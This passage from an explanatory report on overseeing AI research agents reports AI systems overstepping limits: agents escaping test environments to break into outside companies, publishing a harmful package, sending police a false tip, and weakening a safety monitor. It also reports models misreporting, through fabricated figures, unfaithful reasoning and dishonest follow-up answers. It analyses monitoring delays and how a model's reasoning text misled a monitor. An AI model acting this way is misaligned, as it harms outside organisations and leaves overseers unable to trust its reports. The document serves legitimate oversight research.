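The formal terms are a poor guide to how much the public learned. Anthropic did not use its veto over the October review or redact anything, but Jurkovic and colleagues had only the company's own account to work from. In the November assessment, METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing but can't check METR's reasoning. This is a serious limitation because much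 of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic had described a narrower right to redact three weeks earlier. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, and could publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic staff could talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models. Anthropic could require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR could say publicly whether it thought them justified. The announcement and the November assessment may refer to different agreements, but the difference between them is a good reason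 to put the exact redaction categories in writing.

Few laboratories could host a team like this, but they can adopt some of the same terms. A reviewer from another group could receive the full log as well as the draft paper, and have the right to tell the department if the research group withheld something important. Infobae lists expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish as the qualities Anthropic looks for in an evaluator of frontier models. A colleague may have the expertise but still hesitate to criticise a friend's result.

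### Privacy, unpublished research and concentration of power

A complete log may contain unpublished ideas, failed experiments and personal data, so each person who can read it adds some risk. The Straits Times notes that AI companies worry that evaluators working on their premises could take secrets to rivals. In the OpenAI exercise, the researchers used company devices that never left the building. Attackers also target outside reviewers. According to METR (2026), attackers stole a key to METR's account for publicly available models in March and used up a large amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information in either case.

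Chan and colleagues, who proposed identifiers, monitoring and activity logs for agents, raise concerns about privacy and the concentration of power. The company that runs an agent can in principle see all its inputs and outputs, while a tool provider sees only the requests to its own tool. Chan and colleagues point out that companies offering agents would hold substantial power if society came to depend on them. Stored logs could add to that power, because a vendor with logs from thousands of laboratories could see what a whole field was working on long before anyone published.

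The same problem can arise within a university. If a head of department can read every log, a student may hesitate to ask an assistant to test a senior colleague's result. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 2* recommends extensive logging of scientific agents, but warns that treating ordinary biomedical questions as suspicious would harm legitimate research and drive it into less accountable channels. For example, a researcher who switched to a personal account would leave the organisation with no log of that work. The warning is plausible, but the article doesn't measure how often this happens.

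Its proposed remedies include limited retention, restricted access to the monitoring data, and oversight in proportion to the risk. Limited retention leaves less data to leak, but researchers may need the logs for longer. If a laboratory deletes its logs after 90 days and a journal takes nine months to review the paper, nobody can use the logs to answer a referee. A better rule would be to keep the scripts, data versions and results for as long as the laboratory keeps its other research records, and delete personal messages much sooner.

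Recording work in proportion to its risk saves effort and protects routine work. An assistant that adjusts the labels on a plot needs less scrutiny than one that can send data outside the organisation. But someone has to judge the risk beforehand, and the fruit fly task, for example, would probably have seemed too routine to need a detailed record.

Restricted access is the best starting point for most research logs, because it protects privacy without destroying evidence. An organisation can widen access later if a dispute arises, but it can't recover a log that it deleted or never made. The people with access gain power over their colleagues, so the system should record every time someone opens a log and notify the researcher concerned. The organisation should also keep the logs on its own systems where it can, to limit how much data any one vendor accumulates. The harness should not log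 material that the laboratory has no right to keep, such as patient details beyond what the study's approval covers.

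## Whether problems are noticed in time to stop them

The ability to halt a run is of little use to someone who learns of a problem too late. Whether the operator needs an approval gate, live monitoring or a post-run review depends largely on how quickly an action becomes permanent.

### The deadline for a useful stop

Stopping an agent prevents harm only if D + R < T, where D is the detection delay, R is the response time and T is the time until the agent's action can't be undone. Response time runs from when someone able to respond learns of the problem to when the agent has stopped, including the time spent working out what happened and deciding what to do.

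The best figures for fast detection come from OpenAI. In September 2026, an agent in a training run reached the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. ANI's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* gives the same figures. Both reports rely on OpenAI's account, so they don't confirm each other.

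The detection delay lasts until someone opens the alert, so it was up to 18 minutes. The response time adds to this. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out a rule that, for the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the September team had needed the full 30 minutes, they would have stopped the agent about 45 minutes after its action.

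Stopping after either delay would avoid most of the waste from a ten-hour training job that started with the wrong settings. Both delays are too long to save an overwritten file that has no copy, because T is close to zero. If the damage builds up evenly over a period L, stopping it prevents a share of 1 − (D + R)/L. The table applies this formula to invented cases.

| Problem | When it becomes permanent | Saved by a stop after 18 minutes | Saved by a stop after 45 minutes |
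|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-hour training job with a wrong setting | Gradually, over ten hours | 97% of the computing time | 92.5% of the computing time |
| Upload of 500 GB of data at 100 MB per second | Gradually, over 83 minutes | 78% of the data | 46% of the data |
| Message or web form | When it is sent | Nothing | Nothing |
| Overwriting a file that has no copy | When the write finishes | Nothing | Nothing |
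| Dropping rows from an analysis | When someone relies on the result | The whole result | The whole result |

The row for the upload flatters the stop if the data are confidential, since the first few records may do most of the harm.

An alert that comes too late to stop an action can still keep it from being repeated. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form. It submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. An alert could not have undone the first submission, but it might have prevented some of the others if they were far enough apart.

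### When live monitoring is worth the cost

Live monitoring is most valuable when there is time to respond to an alert before an action becomes permanent, but a routine review would come too late. If the action is permanent immediately, the operator needs a gate that checks it beforehand. If nothing is lost by waiting until morning, a review takes fewer resources and the reviewer has the complete record, which Siow and colleagues' live monitor lacked.

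Many research problems can still be corrected after the run. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a model that couldn't retrieve the earnings figures a user had asked for, so it made them up and presented them as data from the requested source. A reviewer who checks the source a week later is still in time if nobody has used the figures. But the model had also searched for exposed access keys and used them without authorisation, which a later review could not have prevented. The operator therefore needed to limit the credentials the model could use as well as check the figures.

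The unequal search in the invented run is an intermediate case. Suppose each of the candidate's 20 settings takes half an hour to train, so the full search takes ten hours. The imbalance first appears when the sixth setting starts, after two and a half hours. Stopping the search 18 minutes later would save 7.2 hours of computing. The morning review would protect the published claim just as well, so live monitoring is worthwhile here only if it costs less than the computing it saves.

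The harm from some actions spreads after the agent has acted. In a cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. If the installations were evenly spaced, there was one every four minutes. Halting the agent would not have removed the package. PyPI's own security systems removed it, but an operator relying on human intervention would have needed to know whom to contact to have it taken down.

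OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident is more encouraging. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Business Today reports that OpenAI later ran the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. Even a response that took several hours would have come in time to prevent the breach.

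OpenAI already knew about the incident when it expanded the system, though, so the replay tests it on a known problem. The replay also can't show how quickly staff would have understood the alert and acted on it. The 30 hours apply only to Hugging Face. The agents had first gained further access within OpenAI's own research environment, and there would have been less time to stop them from doing that.

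This kind of monitoring is expensive. In August, OpenAI estimated that it adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. At that rate, monitoring would add $600 to the $3,000 that Kirgis and colleagues allowed each agent for model use. A laboratory could spend far less by checking only a few simple rules, but it would catch fewer kinds of problem.

False alarms add to the staff time that monitoring requires. At the rates Sun and colleagues measured, GPT-5.6 Luna would flag about 85 of the 100 stretches in a twenty-hour run, or one every 14 minutes. Answering every alert at five minutes each would take about seven hours, and any that arrived while the operator was asleep would wait until morning. A problem the monitor flagged within seconds could then go unnoticed by the operator for several hours.

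Software can avoid this wait by responding on its own. OpenAI argued in August that safeguards must "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". In its internal cybersecurity tests, Anthropic now uses an automated check that blocks any action it recognises as suspicious before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

The weak point in stopping problems is recognising them. Anthropic tested several monitors on the three incidents it had disclosed in July. The new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the check behind auto mode would have blocked two of the three. New monitors that review records after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 case, which concerns Anthropic most. A fast response doesn't help in such a case because the monitor never raises an alert.

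AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic has turned off internet access for Claude in all internal testing until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches unwanted actions online. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes both sandboxes to contain models during research and close monitoring once staff use them internally.

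### Incidents that took months to find

Anthropic found its own incidents much more slowly. It began searching its records for similar incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and examined 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems. Anthropic has since changed its explanation of why the models did so.

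Anthropic found all three incidents within a day of starting to look, so reading time does not explain the delay of about three months. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so there was probably also time to stop them early.

The search missed a batch of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for METR's independent investigation of the incidents, and discovered a fourth incident, from January. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the model had made its task impossible and tried to abandon it, but a flaw in the test setup kept the run going. The model then broke into an outside system, and the session ended only when it ran out of computing budget.

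Anthropic next searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. At one minute per transcript, a person would need about 77 working years to review the 9.2 million, so Anthropic could hardly have reviewed them without a model.

When Anthropic published that result on 9 September, it had not yet discovered another problem. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder through a public web form. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to the police, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, and told them on 7 October.

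Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission also says Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour, and describes the real-world impact of the cases as minimal.

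| Incident | Date of the action | Date of discovery | Time until discovery | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent reaches the internet | September 2026 | Same day | Up to 15 minutes, plus 3 until a person looked | Live monitoring |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | About 3 months | Another company's disclosure |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January 2026 | August 2026 | 6 to 8 months | Collecting records for an outside reviewer |
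| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 72 days | Internal review |

These cases don't allow a fair comparison of the two companies, because OpenAI chose to publish one fast detection and its earlier monitoring also had gaps. The known cases probably make detection look faster than it is, since they leave out incidents that are still undiscovered.

Operators could not rely on the people affected to notice problems. Two of the three organisations in the July disclosure had not noticed the intrusion, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the police learned of the false tip only from Anthropic. They then found it in their own records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The spam filter limited the harm but did not alert anyone that an AI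 agent was sending false information to the police.

### Why discovery took so long

One cause was that the companies had not monitored every kind of work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring of internal agents had left out evaluations, especially those run with outside partners. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live, but generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. OpenAI had also focused its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, and did not monitor every run that used tools.

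Sampling is a reasonable way to estimate how often common problems occur, but it's a poor way to find rare ones. A reviewer who checks a random 10% of runs has a 90% chance of missing an incident confined to a single run. In one of the July incidents, Claude attacked the same organisation in four separate runs, and the reviewer would still have about a 66% chance of missing all four.

Deciding what to monitor based on a model's capability can also leave gaps. ANI reports that OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, along with all internal use of Codex. For somewhat weaker models, it monitors most workloads. This focuses monitoring on the agents that could do the most damage, but sending a web form takes little capability, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false tip, is one of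 Anthropic's smaller models.

Anthropic also didn't know which records it needed to search. Neither the company nor its testing partner realised that the test machines had internet access, so they had no particular reason to look for break-ins. Anthropic's first search then missed the January incident because it didn't include the transcripts from that incident.

A search can also cover the right records but look for the wrong thing. Anthropic's wider search looked for unauthorised access to real systems, but the false tip involved an ordinary form on a public website. Search Engine Journal reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. A monitor that checked only for breaches of those instructions would probably not have stopped the tip.

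Staffing also limited how quickly problems were caught and fixed. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, faster than it could vet them. A person had to judge each environment that automated checks flagged, and problems accumulated faster than staff could fix them. Reviewers also dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer. These flags concerned training tasks, not the runs in which the incidents occurred, but alerts about research runs could easily pile up or be wrongly dismissed too.

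Finally, the delay continues for the people affected until someone tells them. An organisation can't change a stolen password before it knows about the theft. Anthropic notified its testing partner and the three organisations on 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents, whereas the police waited nine days on top of the 72. ITPro quotes OpenAI as admitting that it had often held back findings about misalignment until it could combine several in one report. Waiting may be acceptable for research findings, but it is a bad way to handle an incident when someone outside the company still has something to protect.

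### What a small laboratory can copy

A laboratory can't search 481 million transcripts, but it has far fewer places to look. It can start by listing every computer and account that can run an assistant, and where each one stores its logs. Once a week, someone can compare the logs with an independent count of runs, such as the cluster's job records. If the cluster lists 40 runs and the archive has 37, the three missing logs deserve attention before anyone reads the rest. The comparison takes a few minutes and would reveal an unknown batch of records much sooner than a request from an outside reviewer would.

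Several practices that Anthropic now asks of outside testers also suit an ordinary research group. One is to verify before each evaluation that the environment is isolated. A laboratory can do this with a short script that tries to open an outside website and write to a protected folder, and cancels the run if either attempt succeeds. Another is to confirm that the task is possible, because an agent facing an impossible task often looks for another way to complete it. The January incident suggests that the agent should also be able to end the run itself and report why.

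Anthropic recommends telling the agent "You should not access the internet" rather than telling it that it has no access. If the network settings are wrong and the agent can get online, the prohibition still applies, whereas a false statement that it has no access may lead it to misread what it finds.

Anthropic also asks testers to tell the monitor the permitted scope of the task, and to have it alert a person and end the run if the agent exceeds that scope. A small group could begin with a few rules that ordinary software can check, such as contact with a new outside address or an unexpected rise in spending. During the day, an alert may be enough. At night, the harness should pause the run before notifying the operator. A false alarm at 2 a.m. would then lose seven hours if nobody looked until nine. That is tolerable once a month but not every night, so only the most serious rules should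 trigger a pause.

The laboratory should also measure its own delay. Someone can stage a harmless violation, such as a request to a test website, without telling the person on duty, and record how long the run takes to stop. If the delay is 40 minutes during the day and seven hours at night, the operator can allow some actions, perhaps a long upload of public data, without a gate during the day but require one at night.

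## Whether the record shows why the agent acted

An operator can often stop a problem without knowing its cause, but the cause matters afterwards, when the operator has to decide what to change and which of the assistant's other results to recheck. A full log gives visibility, meaning the operator can see which steps the assistant took. Explainability is harder to get because it requires knowing why the assistant took them. Passi and Singh list questions that users often can't answer even with all the records, such as why the agent chose a tool, relaxed a constraint or changed its strategy halfway through.

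Four kinds of evidence bear on an agent's intent.

| Evidence | Example from the invented run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns of action | The assistant dropped 412 rows and gave the candidate more settings | Different aims can produce the same actions |
| Reasoning text | A sentence about missing values, written before the script | It may leave out what influenced the model |
| Explanation given afterwards | The assistant's answer when the operator asks about the rows | The answer can depend on how the operator asks |
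| Rerun under changed conditions | A new run on data where dropping rows lowers the score | The new run may differ in other ways too |

### What actions alone can show

*Scheming in the wild* (2026) searches public sources for cases in which AI systems appear to work against their users. One example is a coding agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete. The agent may have an aim that conflicts with the user's, or it may have misunderstood or forgotten the instructions. The classifier that scores the incidents is instructed to assume ordinary error when it is uncertain. This default is reasonable for current models, but it will become less convincing as models get better at following instructions.

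In the four incidents where Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems, a list of commands would not have revealed how differently the models described their situation. Mythos 5 and an internal research model wrote that they were in a simulation. Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. The early version of Opus 4.6 never called its environment a simulation, but SecurityWeek reports that it treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning.

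If the log shows that an assistant calculated its score with and without the incomplete rows and then kept the higher one, the score probably influenced the choice. Repeated choices can also be evidence of a preference. Suppose an assistant makes one arbitrary choice between two options in each of ten runs, and the choice favours the candidate every time. An assistant with no preference would do this, on average, only once in 1,024 sets of ten runs. But the pattern would not show whether the assistant wanted a high score or was trying to confirm what the operator seemed to hope for.

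### Reasoning text comes before the action

Passi and Singh are sceptical of reasoning text, usually called chain-of-thought reasoning, and describe it as an "after-the-fact explanation" that the model produces when prompted. That description fits an answer to a question asked after the task is over, but not the reasoning text in a research assistant's log. A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it, so reasoning written before a tool call can affect the call.

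Anthropic has direct evidence of this from the internal research model, which stopped its attack after it recognised the name of a real company. Anthropic restarted the run from that point many times and supplied the opening of the model's reasoning. When Anthropic wrote that the situation was real, the model backed off in every rerun. It backed off in 14% of reruns with a neutral opening, and in none with an opening that described the internet as simulated.

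The experiment shows that reasoning text can change what a model does next. It doesn't show that a model's own reasoning text includes everything that influenced the model, so this part of Passi and Singh's doubt remains. They warn that such accounts can be incomplete, inaccurate or deceptive in ways that are hard to detect.

Some reasoning also comes too late to affect the answer. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* describes tests with probes, which read a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it works). The tests showed that models sometimes keep writing reasoning after they have settled on an answer, depending on how difficult the task is. Stopping the reasoning early cut token use by up to 68% with little loss of accuracy. The reasoning written after a model has settled on an answer is close to what Passi and Singh describe, even though it comes before the final answer.

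### Planting a reason and looking for it

Researchers can't look up a model's true reason for an answer, so they create cases where they can infer one. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they conclude that the hint influenced it and check whether the reasoning text describes that influence.

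Anthropic published the best-known early study of this kind in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the study used six types of hint, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In a related experiment, models that learned in training to exploit the hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 are now old, and two models are too few to support a general claim.

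Young tested 12 open-weight models from nine families on 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for 41,832 runs in all. One hint changed the order of the options and rarely changed the answer. The other five were written statements, and they changed the answer to the suggested one in 10,276 runs, about a third of the time.

Young then used two methods to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. In the main method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, certain key phrases counted as acknowledgement, and three other models judged the remaining cases.

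| Hint | Acknowledged, main method | Acknowledged, second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
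| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Acknowledgement varied even more between models, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale with the main method, and larger models were not clearly better. An operator therefore can't assume that one model's figure applies to another.

The hint about the grader is the most relevant to an assistant that tries to maximize a score. The models failed to acknowledge it in about 22% of the cases where it changed their answer. The hint about an earlier answer is similar to what happens when an assistant sticks with its first result, and the models failed to acknowledge that hint's influence in almost two thirds of cases.

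These percentages depend heavily on how acknowledgement is judged. For the professor hint, the two methods differ by more than 43 points, perhaps because a model can mention the professor without acknowledging that it relied on the professor's view. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in 2025. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement, so the higher score is not good evidence that models have become more open.

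A more useful result for operators is that the reasoning text often mentions influences that the final answer omits. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The model mentioned the hint only in its reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both its reasoning and its answer in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. A reviewer could therefore find a mention in about 88% of cases by reading the reasoning text, compared with 33% by reading only the answer. The study counted keywords, so a mention doesn't prove that the model understood the hint's effect. Still, the gap is a strong reason to keep the reasoning text and not rely on the assistant's report.

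In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that these tests count incomplete accounts as unfaithful. A model computes in many places at once, and a short text can't describe all of it. On questions that require several linked facts, reasoning that failed the hint test often passed other tests of faithfulness, and for some models this happened in more than half of such cases. Models also mentioned hints much more often when they had room to write more.

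The objection is a good reason not to call every omission dishonest, but it doesn't help an operator much, because an influence left out for lack of space is as invisible as one the model hides. Mehta (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, also concludes that reading the reasoning is not enough to catch hidden influences. Some models even argue for the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, detected this by probing the models' activations, but an operator using a hosted model normally can't access them.

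A research run also differs from a multiple-choice question because it can contain hundreds of decisions, each with several causes, and nobody has planted a known cause. An operator can't use the hint experiments to estimate how often an assistant will leave out a reason during a long analysis, but the experiments do show that an assistant's failure to mention a reason is only weak evidence that the reason played no part.

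### How Anthropic changed its explanation

Anthropic's account of its incidents is an example of investigators relying too much on reasoning text. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The instructions had wrongly stated that the models had no internet access. The models' reasoning often described real systems as part of a simulation, so Anthropic concluded that the models had believed the instructions and that this belief was arguably reasonable.

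In September, Anthropic withdrew that conclusion, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed when its only evidence was what Claude had said. It now attributed the models' behaviour to biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively to justify what they were doing) and recklessness (continuing to pursue a task even when this could cause harm). The operational failure remains part of the explanation, because isolating the test environment properly would have prevented the incidents. Anthropic still finds no sign that the models had goals beyond the task.

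The clearest evidence of bias concerns Mythos 5, the model that published a harmful software package. Anthropic showed the tool results from the run, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly identified evidence as real only three times, or in about 1% of its actions.

Mythos 5 could evidently recognise the signs of a real system, so something in the context of the run changed how it interpreted them. Some of the difference may be innocent, since the copies had not been told there was no internet access. But this explanation weakens as the evidence accumulates, and Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet it had reached was real.

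The model's reasoning also explains why Anthropic's monitor for finished runs would have missed this incident. Anthropic found that the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model had written in its reasoning that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. By contrast, it would probably have missed the internal research model's attack if that model had not written about the harm it had caused. It makes sense to run a monitor twice, with and without the reasoning text, and have a person look at the cases where the results differ.

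### Asking the agent afterwards

An operator can also ask the assistant why it did something. Anthropic did this by copying the record up to a chosen point, adding a question and collecting many answers.

Opus 4.7 said yes 75% of the time when asked whether it had authorisation to access the real company's system. When it was then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not cover one. A reviewer who asked only the first question would have got a very different account.

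Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read. The rate varied even more over the course of the run, peaking at about 88% shortly after the model decided to upload the package and falling close to zero by the time it published the package. When the model admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. At least some of these answers can't have been honest reports of what the model believed.

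The model may also have no explanation to report. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* describes models trained to sort lists, look up linked facts, and play chess and another game without writing any reasoning first. When the researchers then asked the models to explain their moves, they struggled to do so. A research assistant is better able to explain its actions if it can reread its own reasoning text, but then its answer may add little to the log.

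Despite these problems, Anthropic says it trusts reasoning text and follow-up answers more than its other methods, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting them. The most useful answers are those the operator can check. For example, if the assistant says it dropped the rows because of an instruction in a project file, the operator can open the file, but there is no similar way to check a claim that it was trying to be careful. An open question is also a better way to begin, since "Did you drop these rows to raise the score?" suggests an answer.

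### Rerunning the decision under changed conditions

An operator can test an agent's stated reason for an action by changing the circumstances it refers to and rerunning the agent. If an agent acted because it believed its environment was simulated, clear signs of a real environment should make it less likely to act. Anthropic edited the records of the incidents in this way, restarted the models from the edited points, and had a language model judge whether they still took the harmful action.

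| Model | Change to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs of a real system, such as genuine-looking certificates | Statements that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but actions outside the test environment stayed at about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating plainly that the host was on the public internet | Uploads by the original route fell to 0%, though in 22% of reruns the model looked for a simulated alternative |
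| Opus 4.7 | Added a domain record for an established business | Actions against the company went from 69% to 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a banner saying that access was not permitted | Actions against the company fell to 23%, almost all of them only reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note forbidding access | Actions against the company fell to 0% |

The reruns support Opus 4.7's own account, which was that the company was real but part of the exercise. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed the model's behaviour, while evidence that the model had no permission changed it considerably. Its assumption that it was authorised therefore seems to have affected what it did, although it had made no serious attempt to check.

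In the reruns, stronger evidence changed what Mythos 5 wrote about its environment but did not clearly change what it did. Its belief that it was in a simulation therefore can't fully explain its actions, but the belief had some effect, since an unambiguous statement stopped the original upload. One interpretation is that the model continued for as long as it could find any reason to call the target simulated.

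Momentum may also have played a part. A reminder to stay within the scope of the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the action, but in 40% when it came three turns earlier. An operator should therefore not expect a rule added at the start of a twenty-hour run to have the same effect in the final hour.

Reruns can also show that an apparently good decision was partly luck. In July, Anthropic pointed out that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped once it realised that its target was real. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. At that rate, there is about a one in three chance that the model would not back off in any of 20 reruns. The original log records only one outcome, which a reader could easily mistake for the model's normal behaviour.

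The method has several limits. The edits may look unnatural, and another model simulated the tool results that followed them. The reruns began partway through, after the models had written a lot of reasoning and sometimes done harm. Anthropic was investigating its own products and used models to grade many of the outputs, so METR's independent investigation should be a valuable check.

Anthropic also used interpretability tools that try to translate a model's activations into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the tools produced a signal that the environment was real. But these tools can produce false output, and Anthropic treats the results as weak evidence.

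Even a small edit can change more than the researcher wants. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) examined why web-browsing agents choose page elements that don't exist. Removing the valid option an agent had chosen produced this error in only 38% of cases, and the run took a different course within one step. Two complete runs of a research project would be even harder to compare, so it is better to restart many times from just before a decision and look only at the next few actions.

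*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes a more formal version of this approach. The method first checks whether the agent had enough influence over the outcome for its behaviour to be informative. It then generates situations similar to the original and looks in each for evidence that the agent acted intentionally. If the evidence is inconclusive, it generates more situations, up to a limit the user sets. An operator could borrow this limit, because investigating motive can take far more time than the decision is worth.

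### The odds in the invented run

The invented run shows how much each kind of evidence can contribute. Suppose the operator has two explanations for the 412 dropped rows. The first is habit, where the assistant removes incomplete rows because analysis scripts often do. The second is score-seeking, where it removes them because it expects them to be difficult cases that would lower its accuracy. The operator starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favor of habit.

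The operator updates the odds by multiplying them by the ratio of the new evidence's probability under habit to its probability under score-seeking. If both explanations make dropping the rows equally likely, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1 after the operator reads the log. A more detailed record of the same action would not help, because the operator already knows that it happened.

A rerun can help if the two explanations predict different behaviour. The operator makes a copy of the data in which the incomplete rows are easy cases, so that dropping them lowers the score, and shows the assistant its score with and without them. This time the assistant keeps the rows. Suppose the probability of this is 0.1 if the assistant drops incomplete rows out of habit and 0.9 if it is seeking a higher score. The odds in favour of habit then fall from 9 to 1 to 9 × 0.1/0.9 = 1, or 1 to 1.

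The same calculation works for other evidence. Each row of the table starts again from 9 to 1, and all the probabilities are assumptions.

| Evidence | Probability under habit | Probability under score-seeking | New odds, habit to score-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log shows the dropped rows | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 to 1 |
| The reasoning text says that dropping them will raise the score | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1 to 2.2 |
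| The reasoning text says nothing about the score | 0.98 | 0.6 | 14.7 to 1 |
| The assistant says afterwards that dropping rows is standard practice | 0.95 | 0.9 | 9.5 to 1 |
| The assistant keeps the rows in the rerun | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 to 1 |
| The assistant drops the rows in the rerun | 0.9 | 0.1 | 81 to 1 |

The 0.4 rate at which a score-seeking assistant mentions the score is close to the lowest acknowledgement rate in Young's study. At that rate, a sentence about raising the score increases the odds that the assistant was score-seeking by a factor of 20, while the absence of one reduces them by a factor of only about 1.6. Reasoning text is therefore worth searching for admissions, even if finding none can't rule out score-seeking. The assistant's later explanation is barely useful as evidence, because it would probably be the same whether or not the assistant was seeking the score.

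The result of 1 to 1 depends on the starting odds. If the operator had started at 99 to 1, the same rerun would leave the odds at 11 to 1. Several reruns would give stronger evidence, but only if they are reasonably independent, so the operator should use different datasets. There may be a third explanation, such as a line in an old project file, and the operator should look for that before doing any reruns. Each rerun here would take only a few minutes, because the assistant drops the rows early and the operator can stop it there.

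The odds are useful when they change a decision. Suppose that rechecking the assistant's earlier results takes 4 hours and that, if the assistant was score-seeking, the recheck would prevent an error that takes 20 hours to correct later. At odds of 9 to 1 against score-seeking, the chance of it is 10% and the recheck saves an expected 2 hours, which is less than the 4 hours it takes. At 1 to 1, the chance is 50% and the expected saving is 10 hours, so the recheck is worthwhile.

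### Judgements that need no motive

Sometimes even the developer can't explain what its agents did. In October, OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for why agents had weakened a safety system (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). An operator in that position can still make three judgements without explaining why the agents acted.

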